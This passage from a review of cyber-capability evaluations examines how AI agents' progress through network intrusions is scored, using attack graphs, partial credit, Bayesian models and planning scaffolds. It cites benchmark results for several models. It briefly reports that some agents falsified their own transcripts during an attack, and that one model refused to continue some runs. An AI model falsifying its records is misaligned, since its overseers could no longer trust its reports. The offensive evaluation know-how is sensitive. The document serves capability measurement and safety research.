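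The result is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between items. Each step has links to its goal, the earlier results it needs, a command that works, and often other commands that achieve the same thing. A link can also mark a tool as a poor choice in a particular situation, such as a tool that guesses file names when the server already lists its files.

At each step, the agent has to predict the next command, the next goal, or the information the next step should reveal. A language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the prediction matches the graph. Evaluators can set it to accept either the original solution only or any stored alternative. The judge can also mark a prediction as too detailed, in which case the agent continues until the judge can tell whether it has completed the step.

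With GPT-5.1 also acting as the agent, the average scores were 0.60 for commands, 0.72 for goals and 0.62 for expected information. The agent was better at saying what to do next than how to do it, but it didn't complete any of the seven machines. This isn't surprising, because the machines have 16 steps on average, and an agent with an independent 0.6 chance of getting each step right would complete all 16 about once in 3,500 tries.

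BraceGreen does not really test path choice, because the system gives the agent the correct answer after each step. The agent therefore never has to recover from following a wrong route. Most of the alternatives are also different commands for the same step, not different routes. Schlör and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are mainly linear. In the fictional network, a linear graph might put the attack on *f* before the search for *c*. An agent that suggested searching first would be marked wrong, although either order works. The team plans to allow independent steps in any order.

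Nobody has yet measured how well the judge agrees with human experts, and the team calls doing so an important next step. Using the same model as agent and judge is also risky, because the model might be more likely to accept its own mistakes.

### A defensive task without a fixed route

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs to test AI investigators instead of attackers. The agent receives a security alert and has to search a company's logs for a related fact, such as which account an intruder used. The graph links alerts to the accounts, machines and addresses they mention, and the shortest path between two alerts serves as a reference solution.

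A correct answer earns full marks regardless of the route. In one example, the reference solution has two steps, but the agent reached the answer after a long detour through email records. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains facts from the reference path. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 out of 1.

This avoids penalizing an agent that finds the answer by another route, but it doesn't show how efficiently the agent searched. It also makes judging easier. Wu and colleagues checked 163 of the AI judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them, which they attribute partly to the answers being short. That result doesn't apply to a judge that has to interpret a long attack log.

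### Errors in reading the log

Measures of path choice are sensitive to mistakes in matching the log to the graph. If a judge identifies each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get every step of a five-step path right 77 per cent of the time. For a 20-step path, this falls to 36 per cent.

Automatic keyword matching takes little effort but can be unreliable. Singer and colleagues used it to detect completed tasks by searching the agent's output for words from the reference solution's output. They acknowledge that an agent could complete a task without producing any of those words, so they also reviewed logs by hand.

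Milner and colleagues tried keywords on a harder task, identifying answers that agents had obtained without demonstrating an attack. Their keyword detector flagged 29.0 per cent of those answers and 28.2 per cent of the answers backed by a demonstrated attack, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command can be part of a real attack or merely display an exposed answer, depending on what came before it.

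Their main method used two language models from different companies as judges. The judges labelled each step from the agent's action and its result, without relying on the agent's own explanation. Security researchers then reviewed a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and with 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated an attack. This is fairly good agreement on whole attempts, but the review did not measure how often the judges labelled individual steps correctly.

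These checks can change which model looks best. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for demonstrated attacks, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 per cent. The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the old one.

Evaluators can rely less on judges by putting evidence in the network. Jiang and colleagues placed a hidden objective in each of the three layers of RangeBench's networks, which shows how far an agent got. A secret on *f* would prove that an agent had reached the file server, but it would not show whether the agent came from *w* or *s*. To determine that, evaluators also need a record of connections, preferably one kept by the network, because agents can falsify their own transcripts, as some did during the Hugging Face attack.

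The graph can also help catch errors. If the reconstructed path shows an agent logging in to the database without finding the credential, the judge may have overlooked a step or the agent may have used a route missing from the graph. A person should check the log before the run is scored.

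## How is an unfinished intrusion scored?

Many runs end before the agent reaches its goal, and pass-or-fail scoring records them all as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, but the success rate doesn't show whether it nearly succeeded or made no progress. Evaluators therefore often give partial credit, most commonly by counting completed steps.

### Counting steps

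The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones, a cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests from April 2026 in which Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps and finishing no runs.

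Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps doesn't describe a typical run. Its three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. Most of its lead came from the finished runs. A model that got stuck at step 22 every time would have the same average but would never take over the network.

The score also depends on when the evaluators stop the run. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The increase from three to six could be luck, since each version had only ten runs. But the later version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

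Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI cautions that the model's failure doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. When steps have a fixed order, an agent gets no credit for steps beyond the point where it gets stuck, even those it might have found easy.

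A fixed list also favours one route. Suppose agent A has broken into the web server *w* in the fictional network, while agent B has broken into the staff computer *s* and found the credential *c* there. If the designers listed the four steps of the route through *s*, A scores 0 and B scores 2. If they listed the route through *w*, A scores 1 and B scores 0.

### Steps of unequal size

A simple count of completed steps treats every step as equally difficult. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that instead rates how difficult each step is for humans. Irregular applied it to a ten-step exercise modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. Collecting some data late in the exercise scored 0.8, while moving to a second machine with stolen credentials scored 3.4.

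The scale is roughly exponential, so the difference in difficulty is larger than it looks from these numbers. SOLVE+ combines step scores by raising *e* to the power of each score, adding the results, subtracting one less than the number of steps, and taking the natural logarithm. The step that scored 3.4 is therefore about 13 times as difficult as the one that scored 0.8, since *e*^(3.4 − 0.8) is about 13. The two hardest of the exercise's ten steps make up nearly half of the total difficulty, so an agent that completed the other eight would still have nearly half of the difficulty ahead of it.

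SOLVE+ also rates planning and orchestration, but only once for the whole exercise. The ratings for individual steps therefore can't show where choosing a route is hard.

The score also depends on how designers divide an attack into steps. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) breaks each of 33 hacking tasks into detailed "command milestones" and groups these into broader "stage milestones". One task has eight command milestones in six stages. An agent that finds a weak password and logs in, but gets no further, has completed four of the eight command milestones (50 per cent) and two of the six stages (33 per cent). The benchmark calculates its progress rate from the command milestones, and submitting the final answer counts as much as gaining full control of the machine.

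Gioacchini and colleagues word the milestones broadly enough to accept different methods of finding the password. This allows for different ways of doing a step, but not for routes that skip it. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* uses eleven milestones that include parallel paths, and people judge which ones each agent reached.

### Scoring the agent's position

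With an attack graph, evaluators can ask what the agent is able to do from its current position, whatever route it took to get there. They can describe that position in several ways:

- The privilege set is everything the agent holds.
- Reachability is the share of the network's machines that the agent can connect to.
- Asset value is the total worth of the data or machines it has captured.
- Distance to the goal is the fewest further actions that could complete the attack.
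- The chance of finishing is the probability of reaching the goal from the current position.

Suppose the database runs on its own machine, which agents A and B can reach only from the file server *f*. Neither agent has failed at anything yet.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege set | *w* | *s* and *c* |
| Reachability | 3 of 4 machines | 3 of 4 machines |
| Asset value (only the database counts) | 0 | 0 |
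| Distance to the goal | 3 actions | 2 actions |
| Chance of finishing | 0.365 | 0.65 |

A still has to take *f*, find *c* and log in, while B only has to take *f* and log in. The chance of finishing also includes the fallback routes, assuming each agent may try every untried action once.

For A, the result depends on whether it can also break into *s*:

1. If the break-in works (0.5), A has two ways to get *f*, with a combined chance of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It also has two ways to get *c*, with a combined chance of 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. The chance of getting both is 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63.
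2. If the break-in fails (0.5), A has to get both from *w*, with a chance of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.
3. The total is 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.365.

B has a 0.5 chance of taking *f* from *s*. If that fails, it has a 0.30 chance of getting *f* through *w*, so its total chance of getting *f* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65.

An attacker who has not started has about a 0.30 chance of success, so breaking into *w* improved A's prospects only slightly. A would still have completed a quarter of the attack according to a list based on the route through *w*.

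### How each measure can mislead

The privilege set loses the least information, but it isn't a number and often can't rank two agents. An agent with *w*, *s* and *c* is at least as well placed as one with only *s* and *c*, if both have the same untried actions. But A and B each hold a privilege that the other lacks, so an evaluator must decide what each privilege is worth in order to rank them.

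Counting reachable machines can give credit for useless access. If *w* could also connect to 16 printers that offer no route onward, A could reach 19 of the network's 20 machines and B only 3, although B is much closer to the database.

Scoring by asset value suits an attack like the one on Equifax, where each additional database added to the theft. If there is only one valuable target, the score stays at zero until the end of the attack. The score also depends on whose valuation the evaluators use, since a machine that its owner can replace cheaply may be very useful to an attacker.

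The distance to the goal ignores difficulty. These are some other positions in the fictional network, again for an agent that hasn't failed at anything:

| Privileges held | Distance to the goal | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| *s* and *f* | 2 | 0.824 |
| *w* and *s* | 3 | 0.630 |
| *s* only | 3 | 0.538 |
| *w* and *f* | 2 | 0.520 |

An agent with only *s* has a slightly better chance than one with *w* and *f*, even though it has completed fewer steps and has further to go. The agent with *w* and *f* still needs the credential, which is hard to find from *w*.

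Past failures also affect the score. If A has already searched *w* and found no credential, it still holds *w*, but its distance rises from 3 to 4 and its chance of finishing falls to 0.30. Evaluators who record only privileges would miss this change.

The chance of finishing accounts for difficulty and failures, but it is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose that a weaker agent has half the listed chance of success at every action except the login. Its chance of finishing would be about 0.07 from A's position and about 0.31 from B's. The chance from B's position is now more than four times the chance from A's, whereas it was less than twice as high with the original probabilities. The calculation also assumes that the agent will try every remaining option, so it overestimates the chance of finishing for an agent that gives up early.

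### Credit for machines and accounts

Some benchmarks already give credit for privileges instead of steps. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses eight practice networks with 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys or supporting machines outside the intended attack. An agent proves it has captured a machine by leaving a file there, and on some machines the file has to go in a folder that only an administrator can write to.

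The single-run scores are all multiples of 1/41, so the decoys evidently don't count towards them. This avoids the printer problem, but agents earn credit only for capturing machines, not for gaining other privileges. In one network, the intended route was to search a company wiki for credentials and use them to reach a store of source code. Agents captured the wiki server but didn't search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. An agent that found the credentials and then ran out of time would have earned no more than they did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may undercount partial progress and other valid routes.

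The scoring may also have affected the agents' choices. They were told in their instructions that capturing many machines at a basic level usually scores better than gaining full control of one. An agent that concentrated on a single important machine would have gone against this advice, even if that was the best way into the rest of the network.

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) counts the accounts that the system captures on an Active Directory network. An account counts as captured only if the system obtained its password or successfully used equivalent login data. Every run captured at least one account, and together the runs captured five different ones. Human testers also searched the system's notes for leads, meaning specific weaknesses it had recorded but not yet followed up.

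A lead is a possible edge that the agent has noticed but not taken, so reporting leads separately helps in studying path choice. A lead shouldn't count as a privilege, because it may be a dead end. Counting accounts is also an imperfect measure, because one administrator's account can give more access than all the others together.

### When the agent loses access

An agent that can lose privileges may not end in its best position. Suppose the security team disconnects *s* after B has found the credential. B keeps *c* but must now go through *w*, and its chance of finishing falls from 0.65 to 0.30. An evaluator can score the best position to measure how far the agent can get, or the last position to measure what it kept.

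In *AgentCyberRange*, some machines restart periodically to test whether agents can maintain access, but the scoring program counts a machine as captured once it finds the agent's file there. Each machine's score is therefore the best result so far and doesn't fall if the agent is later locked out.

Counting everything an agent has ever held can overstate even the best position it reached. For example, an agent might take *f*, lose it when the server restarts, and only then find *c*. A step count includes both, but the agent never held them at the same time, so it could not have logged in.

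This problem was less important in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which had no active defenders. AISI also notes that agents faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts. A noisy step therefore earned the same credit as a quiet one, although in a defended network the agent might have lost its foothold by taking it.

### Do rankings change with the measure?

Rankings do change in some benchmarks, but for different reasons. These are the shares of scored machines that agents captured in *AgentCyberRange* when they had only the addresses of the entry points:

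| Model | Single run | Average of three runs | Captured in any of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |

GPT-5.5 leads in every column, but Claude Opus 4.7 rises from joint fourth to second. Much of this is probably chance, since one machine is worth 2.4 percentage points and results varied widely between runs. Liu and colleagues also excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, which may have affected its rank. The last column combines machines from separate runs, so it can describe a position that no agent reached.

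An older example comes from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles. Yan reports in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most puzzles without help, 17.5 per cent. When evaluators guided the agents through each puzzle with a series of smaller questions, o1-preview answered the most, 46.8 per cent. The questions supplied part of the plan, so they changed the task as well as the score.

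In RangeBench, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues' four models rank in the same order whether they are scored by the average share of the chain completed or by the share of complete successes. Each of its chains has only one intended route, so a step count works relatively well there. None of these comparisons scores the same runs with both a step count and the chance of finishing on a network with several routes.

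### What to report together

No single number describes an unfinished run well, but evaluators can report a few results side by side:

- the share of runs that reached the goal, with separate results for the runs that didn't
- the privileges the agent started with, held at its best moment and held at the end
- the attempts that had already failed, and the distance to the goal once the evaluators rule those out
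- the chance of finishing, and where its probabilities came from
- why the run stopped, for example because the agent gave up, refused, or reached its budget

A setup mistake can give agents more starting privileges than the designers intended, as it did in Zero Energy. Scorers should measure progress from the privileges an agent actually had.

Evaluators can also directly measure the chance of finishing. If the network runs on virtual machines, they can save a copy of it when a run stops, then let fresh agents continue from that copy with a list of what the first agent held and had tried. This is expensive, and 20 continuations would still leave a margin of error of about ±0.2. But the method replaces guessed probabilities with results from the agents under test.

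Running fresh agents from the position where the first agent stopped can also help explain why it stopped. If they often finish, the network still had a usable route, and the first agent may have lost track of what it held or which options remained.

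## Can results on separate skills be combined through an attack tree?

Evaluators already test many skills separately, such as finding credentials or exploiting a known flaw. They could put an agent's success rate for each skill on the matching leaf of an attack tree (a basic action at the bottom) and calculate its chance of completing the whole attack. They could then estimate that chance for networks they had never built, or when it is too small to measure directly. For example, an attack with five steps, each with a 0.4 chance of success, succeeds about once in 100 runs. Ten full runs would probably all fail, but ten tests of each step would produce about four successes per step.

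### Calculating the chance

If the branches of a tree are independent, two rules are enough:

- AND: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …
- OR: 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

The second rule works out the chance that every branch fails and subtracts it from one.

The simplest estimate for the fictional network covers only the best route from a single foothold. On this route, the attacker gets both the credential *c* and the file server *f* from the staff computer *s*, with a probability of 0.20. The estimate leaves out everything the attacker could do from the web server *w*.

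The tree includes both machines:

1. The chance of getting *f* is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 through *w* and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 through *s*. The OR gives 1 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.475.
2. The chance of getting *c* is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 through *w* and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 through *s*. The OR gives 1 − 0.88 × 0.60 = 0.472.
3. The AND gives 0.475 × 0.472 ≈ 0.224, and the login always works.

The first two results are correct, but the third is too low. It treats *f* and *c* as independent, although both depend on the same break-ins. To get the exact value, an analyst can take each combination of footholds separately:

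| Footholds | Chance of holding them | Chance of *f* | Chance of *c* | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* and *s* | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.189 |
| Only *w* | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Only *s* | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.299 |

*f* and *c* are independent within each row, so multiplying their probabilities there is valid. Across the rows, they tend to succeed or fail together, because an attacker who has taken *f* must already hold a machine from which to look for *c*. Once *f* is taken, the chance of finding *c* is 0.299 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 0.63 instead of 0.472.

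### Bayesian attack graphs

Listing every combination of footholds soon becomes impractical. A Bayesian attack graph organizes the same calculation by giving each privilege a table. The table lists the attacker's probability of gaining that privilege for each combination of the privileges that lead directly to it. The table for *f* would list 0.75 if the attacker holds both machines, 0.5 for one, and 0 for neither. A program combines the tables to get 0.299. Kordy and colleagues trace the idea to Liu and Man in 2005.

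*Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) gives an example in which ignoring a shared cause makes the result too high. An attacker is active with probability 0.7 and can try to exploit two flaws, with chances of 0.85 and 0.70. Exploiting either flaw can then give control of a server, with chances of 0.65 and 1.00 respectively. The exact chance that the attacker gets control is 0.606. Treating the two branches as independent would give about 0.69, because it ignores that both fail whenever no attacker is active. A shared cause like this makes the true chance lower than the independent estimate at an OR and higher at an AND.

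New evidence can also update the probabilities in these graphs. If the administrator in that example discovers that an attacker controls the server, the chance that the attacker exploited the second flaw rises from 0.49 to 0.81. In the fictional network, an evaluator who sees that an agent has *f* can raise the estimated chance that it has *s* from 0.5 to 0.68. When there are several observations, however, Poolsappasit and colleagues treat them as independent. This repeats the original mistake, since both observations in their larger example come from the same mail server.

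*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) points out that attack graphs almost always contain loops, which a Bayesian network can't have. Poolsappasit and colleagues remove the loops on the grounds that an attacker gains nothing by returning to a privilege they already hold (monotonicity). Exact calculation can also be slow on large graphs. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) used artificial graphs of various shapes to test algorithms that need less time and memory.

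The probabilities are a bigger problem for evaluators of AI. Poolsappasit and colleagues calculate them from public severity scores, which describe how accessible and complex a flaw is. These probabilities are the same for every attacker, so evaluators would have to replace them with the tested agent's own success rates.

### When the leaf results don't fit the attack

The figure of 0.299 is exact for an attacker who has the listed chances and tries every useful action once. A real agent may not match that description. This table changes one assumption at a time:

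| What is different in the real attack | Real chance | The estimate of 0.299 is |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the credential search supplied something that the agent finds only half the time | 0.16 | Too high |
| *f* either has the flaw or doesn't, so attacks from *w* and *s* both work or both fail | 0.24 | Too high |
| The agent has time for only five attempts, including the login | At most 0.23 | Too high |
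| The agent relies on *w* and never tries *s* | 0.06 | Too high |
| The agent can try every action twice, and the second try is independent of the first | 0.72 | Too low |
| *s* holds a forgotten copy of the database | 0.53 | Too low |

These errors can cancel out. If *f* either has the flaw or doesn't, the true chance is 0.236, so the faulty calculation that gave 0.224 is close by luck. A match between the predicted and measured results in one network is therefore weak evidence that the method is sound.

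On RangeBench, the best model completed over three times as many attacks when it was told the targets, flaws and credentials. An evaluator who measures each skill with that information supplied and multiplies the results will overestimate what an agent without it can do.

Success rates can also depend on earlier steps. Multiplying the rates still gives the exact chance of completing every step if each rate is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asks experts for this kind of probability. A separate skill test usually measures the average success rate over many tasks instead. If the agents that get through the first step tend to be on easier networks, as may have happened on RangeBench, the product of these averages will be too low. It can be too high if the early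 steps leave an agent with an unstable connection or a cluttered memory.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of success rates that depend on each other. In a fraction *r* of campaigns every attempt works, and in the rest every attempt fails. Tested separately in fresh campaigns, each of two steps has a success rate of *r*. Multiplying these rates gives *r*² as the chance of completing both steps, but the true chance is *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the estimate is 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the two steps were alternatives, the OR rule would give 0.75, although the true chance is still 0.5.

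They also show how much repeated attempts matter, using a published evaluation in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tests at each of four steps of a task. If every failure sends such a model back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 further attempts at single steps, at 97.5 per cent confidence, before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10. An intruder usually keeps a foothold after a failed attempt at the next machine, so the second figure is more relevant to network attacks.

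Even that result depends on an agent being no more likely to succeed in a real attack than when evaluators start it from a prepared position, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Testing the steps separately can't show whether this assumption holds. The calculation also excludes alternative routes.

### The skill without a leaf

Leaves represent actions, so no leaf represents the choice between them. Three agents could have identical results on every separate test but different chances of reaching the database. The chance is 0.06 for an agent that relies on *w*, 0.20 for one that relies on *s* and 0.299 for one that uses both.

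The OR rule assumes that the agent tries every alternative. Murray and colleagues use a "CHOICE" rule for attackers who can try only one technique, but it requires the probability that the attacker picks each technique as an input. An agent that picks *w* or *s* with equal probability and stays with it has a (0.06 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.13 chance of success.

Evaluators could include the skill of changing route in the calculation. Suppose an agent always starts with *s* and, when it gets stuck, switches to *w* with probability *t*. Its chance of success is 0.20 + 0.099 × *t*. If it switches 40 per cent of the time, the chance is about 0.24. If it always switches, the chance is 0.299, and about a third of that depends on changing route. Tests of the separate actions don't measure *t*. Evaluators can measure it only in a network where the agent has another route to try.

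### Models of AI-enabled cyber risk

Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI and other organizations, have made the most detailed attempt to combine estimates for separate steps. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

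They built the model in stages:

1. They estimated each factor for a world without useful AI from incident data, company reports and law-enforcement figures. One expert reviewed each model.
2. They linked each factor to Cybench or to BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The question was how the factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a task of a given difficulty.
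3. Nine cybersecurity experts answered this for ransomware attacks on small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, language models played the part of the experts.
4. A program repeatedly drew a value for every factor from the ranges the estimators gave, and calculated the damage each time. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of results instead of one number.

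In seven of the nine scenarios, then-current AI raised the estimated damage. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and their estimates of AI's effect varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The language models gave probabilities close to the experts', but often gave lower figures for quantities and expressed less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

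Most of the AI-related numbers in this model are judgements about what a benchmark score implies, not measurements of the step itself. For example, neither benchmark covers social engineering, although several scenarios rely on it. The simulated range also reflects uncertainty only about the inputs, so it doesn't account for alternative routes that the model leaves out.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reuse some of these numbers to help compare AI companies' safety rules. They multiply the chances for successive phases and acknowledge that this ignores correlation between them. They recommend that a mature model use an attack tree or causal graph with dependencies.

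### Predicted and measured success

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared a combined estimate with measured success on tasks other than hacking. They divided ten tasks, mostly from a general benchmark for AI assistants, into milestones. For each task, they ran an agent 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. The milestone tests started from positions the agent had reached in its own runs, which avoided much of the problem of unrealistic starting points.

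The result depended on what counted as success:

- When a full run had to pass every milestone in order, the product of the milestone rates was a good estimate. The measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent interval for only one task.
- When only the final answer mattered, the product was consistently too low, and the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

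Højmark and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions that don't follow the chosen milestones. They had picked highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. In a network with many routes, an estimate based on one route could be much less accurate.

Multiplying the success rates of separate steps works better when a task has only one path. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates success on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, from tests of single moves. The error rate per move stayed stable as the puzzle grew. But every prompt contained the strategy, and the researchers could calculate the correct starting position for each move. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has no such strategy to follow and can't calculate the correct starting point for each step.

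Anterola and colleagues provide the closest comparison for cyberattacks. Their estimates for the phases of taking over a company's network multiply to 0.084, while Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, a rate about seven times as high. The researchers call this gap an open modelling question.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95 per cent interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is about 0.26 to 0.88. But the two figures describe different attacks. The phase estimates come from Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware against small firms, whereas the cyber range involves stealing data and has no active defenders. The range also has no equivalent of the final phase, in which the attacker profits from the ransomware, though leaving that phase out raises the product only to 0.10. The comparison shows that estimates borrowed from a model of another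 attack can be badly wrong for a particular test, but it can't show whether multiplying an agent's own success rates would give a similarly wrong result.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how much depends on the way steps fit together. They built chains of three from RangeBench's library of attacks in four ways, with 200 proposed chains per method:

| How they chose the attacks | Chains that worked from start to finish |
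|---|---|
| At random | 4.0% |
| By descriptions of the flaws and services | 13.5% |
| By the access each attack needs and gives | 43.5% |
| By access and known technical requirements | 60.0% |

A calculation from the separate success rates would give similar predictions for all four groups, because the attacks came from the same library. The large differences between the groups show that evaluators can't combine skill results without an accurate record of preconditions and effects. Even with the best method, only 89 of the 200 chains worked on the first attempt. Some of those failures may have been due to chance. If each attack worked 76 per cent of the time, three in a row would succeed about 44 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

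### An experiment that would test the method

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this question for intrusions. Evaluators would measure one agent's success at each step, use those results to predict its success in a network with several routes, and then run the whole attack to check the prediction. The fictional network is small enough to illustrate the procedure.

The evaluators would first test each action from a prepared position, once with the necessary inputs supplied and once without. Before any full runs, they would record predictions from the best single route, from the attack tree with its branches treated as independent, and from a Bayesian attack graph. They would then run the whole attack with the same agent and limits, and note every time the agent got stuck while another route was open.

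With 50 tests of each uncertain action, the prediction of 0.299 would have a margin of error of about ±0.09, too wide to distinguish it reliably from 0.224. With 200 tests of each, the margin would be about ±0.05. Evaluators would need to run the full attack about 250 times to have a good chance of distinguishing the two values.

The pattern of errors would help explain the result. If the graph's prediction is too high with supplied inputs but accurate without them, the agent's main difficulty is finding things. If it is too high in both versions, the logs may show that the agent often gave up while another route was open. The evaluators could then measure how often the agent switches routes, add that rate to the model, and try to predict results in a second network that connects the same actions differently. Accurate predictions there would be much stronger evidence for the method than a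 good fit to the first network.

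## Do agents find paths better with an explicit tree, graph or planner?

Many researchers have tried to help AI agents find paths by giving them an explicit plan, usually in the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way of planning. These experiments can also show what limits agents. If adding a planning aid alone makes an agent do much better, the agent was having trouble finding a path. If the aid makes no difference, the agent either has trouble with execution or already plans well enough.

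Most planning aids also improve the agent's memory, because they record what it has found and tried. Many contain knowledge from their designers too, such as which attacks suit which software. An agent can therefore succeed more often with an aid without getting better at choosing a route.

### Different plans on the same model

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) sorts hacking systems by how they represent a plan. A linear plan follows one main path. A tree keeps several candidate paths open and lets the agent return to a branching point. A graph also lets paths join, so a finding from one can help with another.

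They ran 13 systems and two ordinary coding agents on 22 web-security challenges, twice each, using the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. Harder challenges earned more points, up to a total of 130:

| Type of plan | Systems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 systems | 32 to 88 |
| Tree | PentestGPT | 18 |
| Graph | LuaN1aoAgent | 83 |
| Graph | VulnBot | 27 |
| Coding agent with a simple prompt | Kimi CLI | 72 |
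| Coding agent with a simple prompt | Claude Code | 69 |

The type of plan did not predict the score well. VulnBot has a graph, but only inside each of three fixed phases, so it can't easily recover later from missing something while gathering information. LuaN1aoAgent revises its task graph as it goes and keeps a second graph of confirmed findings, so its high score may come as much from memory as from planning. The top-scoring system, CTFSOLVER, sends several agents after different leads at once, so no single agent has to abandon a route and go back.

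Peng and colleagues removed the designers' library of attack information from six systems, and four scored higher without it. LuaN1aoAgent's score rose from 83 to 90. Another system's rose from 42 to 57 because its library of sample passwords had kept it from trying others. The smaller changes could be due to chance, since there were only two runs per challenge.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) is more favourable to explicit plans, concluding that they consistently improve results over unguided prompting. The two findings are compatible because a modern coding agent is not really unguided. Claude Code, for example, keeps its own to-do list and condenses its history when it gets too long.

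### Choosing from a fixed list

*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) restricted an agent to a fixed tree of 30 ATT&CK techniques. Each task has a list of tasks that may follow it, and the model must pick from that list. Ordinary code records which tasks the agent has finished or failed. After a failure, the agent goes back to its previous choice and picks something else.

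They compared this with the original PentestGPT, in which the model writes and updates its own tree. In both cases a person ran the commands. The test used ten practice machines with 103 subtasks in total:

| Model | Subtasks completed with its own tree | With the fixed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

The weaker models seem to have gained mainly from better record-keeping. When Gemini 1.5 maintained its own tree, it kept restarting the plan and asking for a scan whose results it already had. Such lapses could end an attempt, because the rules stopped it after three repetitive or unhelpful answers in a row. But the tree the models were given also showed which techniques tend to follow which. Nakano and colleagues didn't test a version in which code kept the records and the model could choose any task, so it is unclear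 how much the record-keeping and the guidance on technique order each contributed.

The fixed tree mostly made GPT-4 more efficient. With the tree, GPT-4 needed less than half as many queries, but it completed only three more subtasks and fully solved five machines, the same number as without it.

### Handing the order to a planner

CheckMate, the system in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, combines a language model with a classical planner. Its designers define the actions in advance. The planner works out which actions are possible, an agent carries one out, and software turns the output into facts for the planner. When the planner finds a complete route to the goal, CheckMate follows it. Until then, the language model chooses among the possible actions, so it still determines much of the route.

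The planner assumes monotonicity, since it only adds facts and never removes them. It also makes the closed-world assumption, so when it runs out of actions, it reports that the target is unsolvable.

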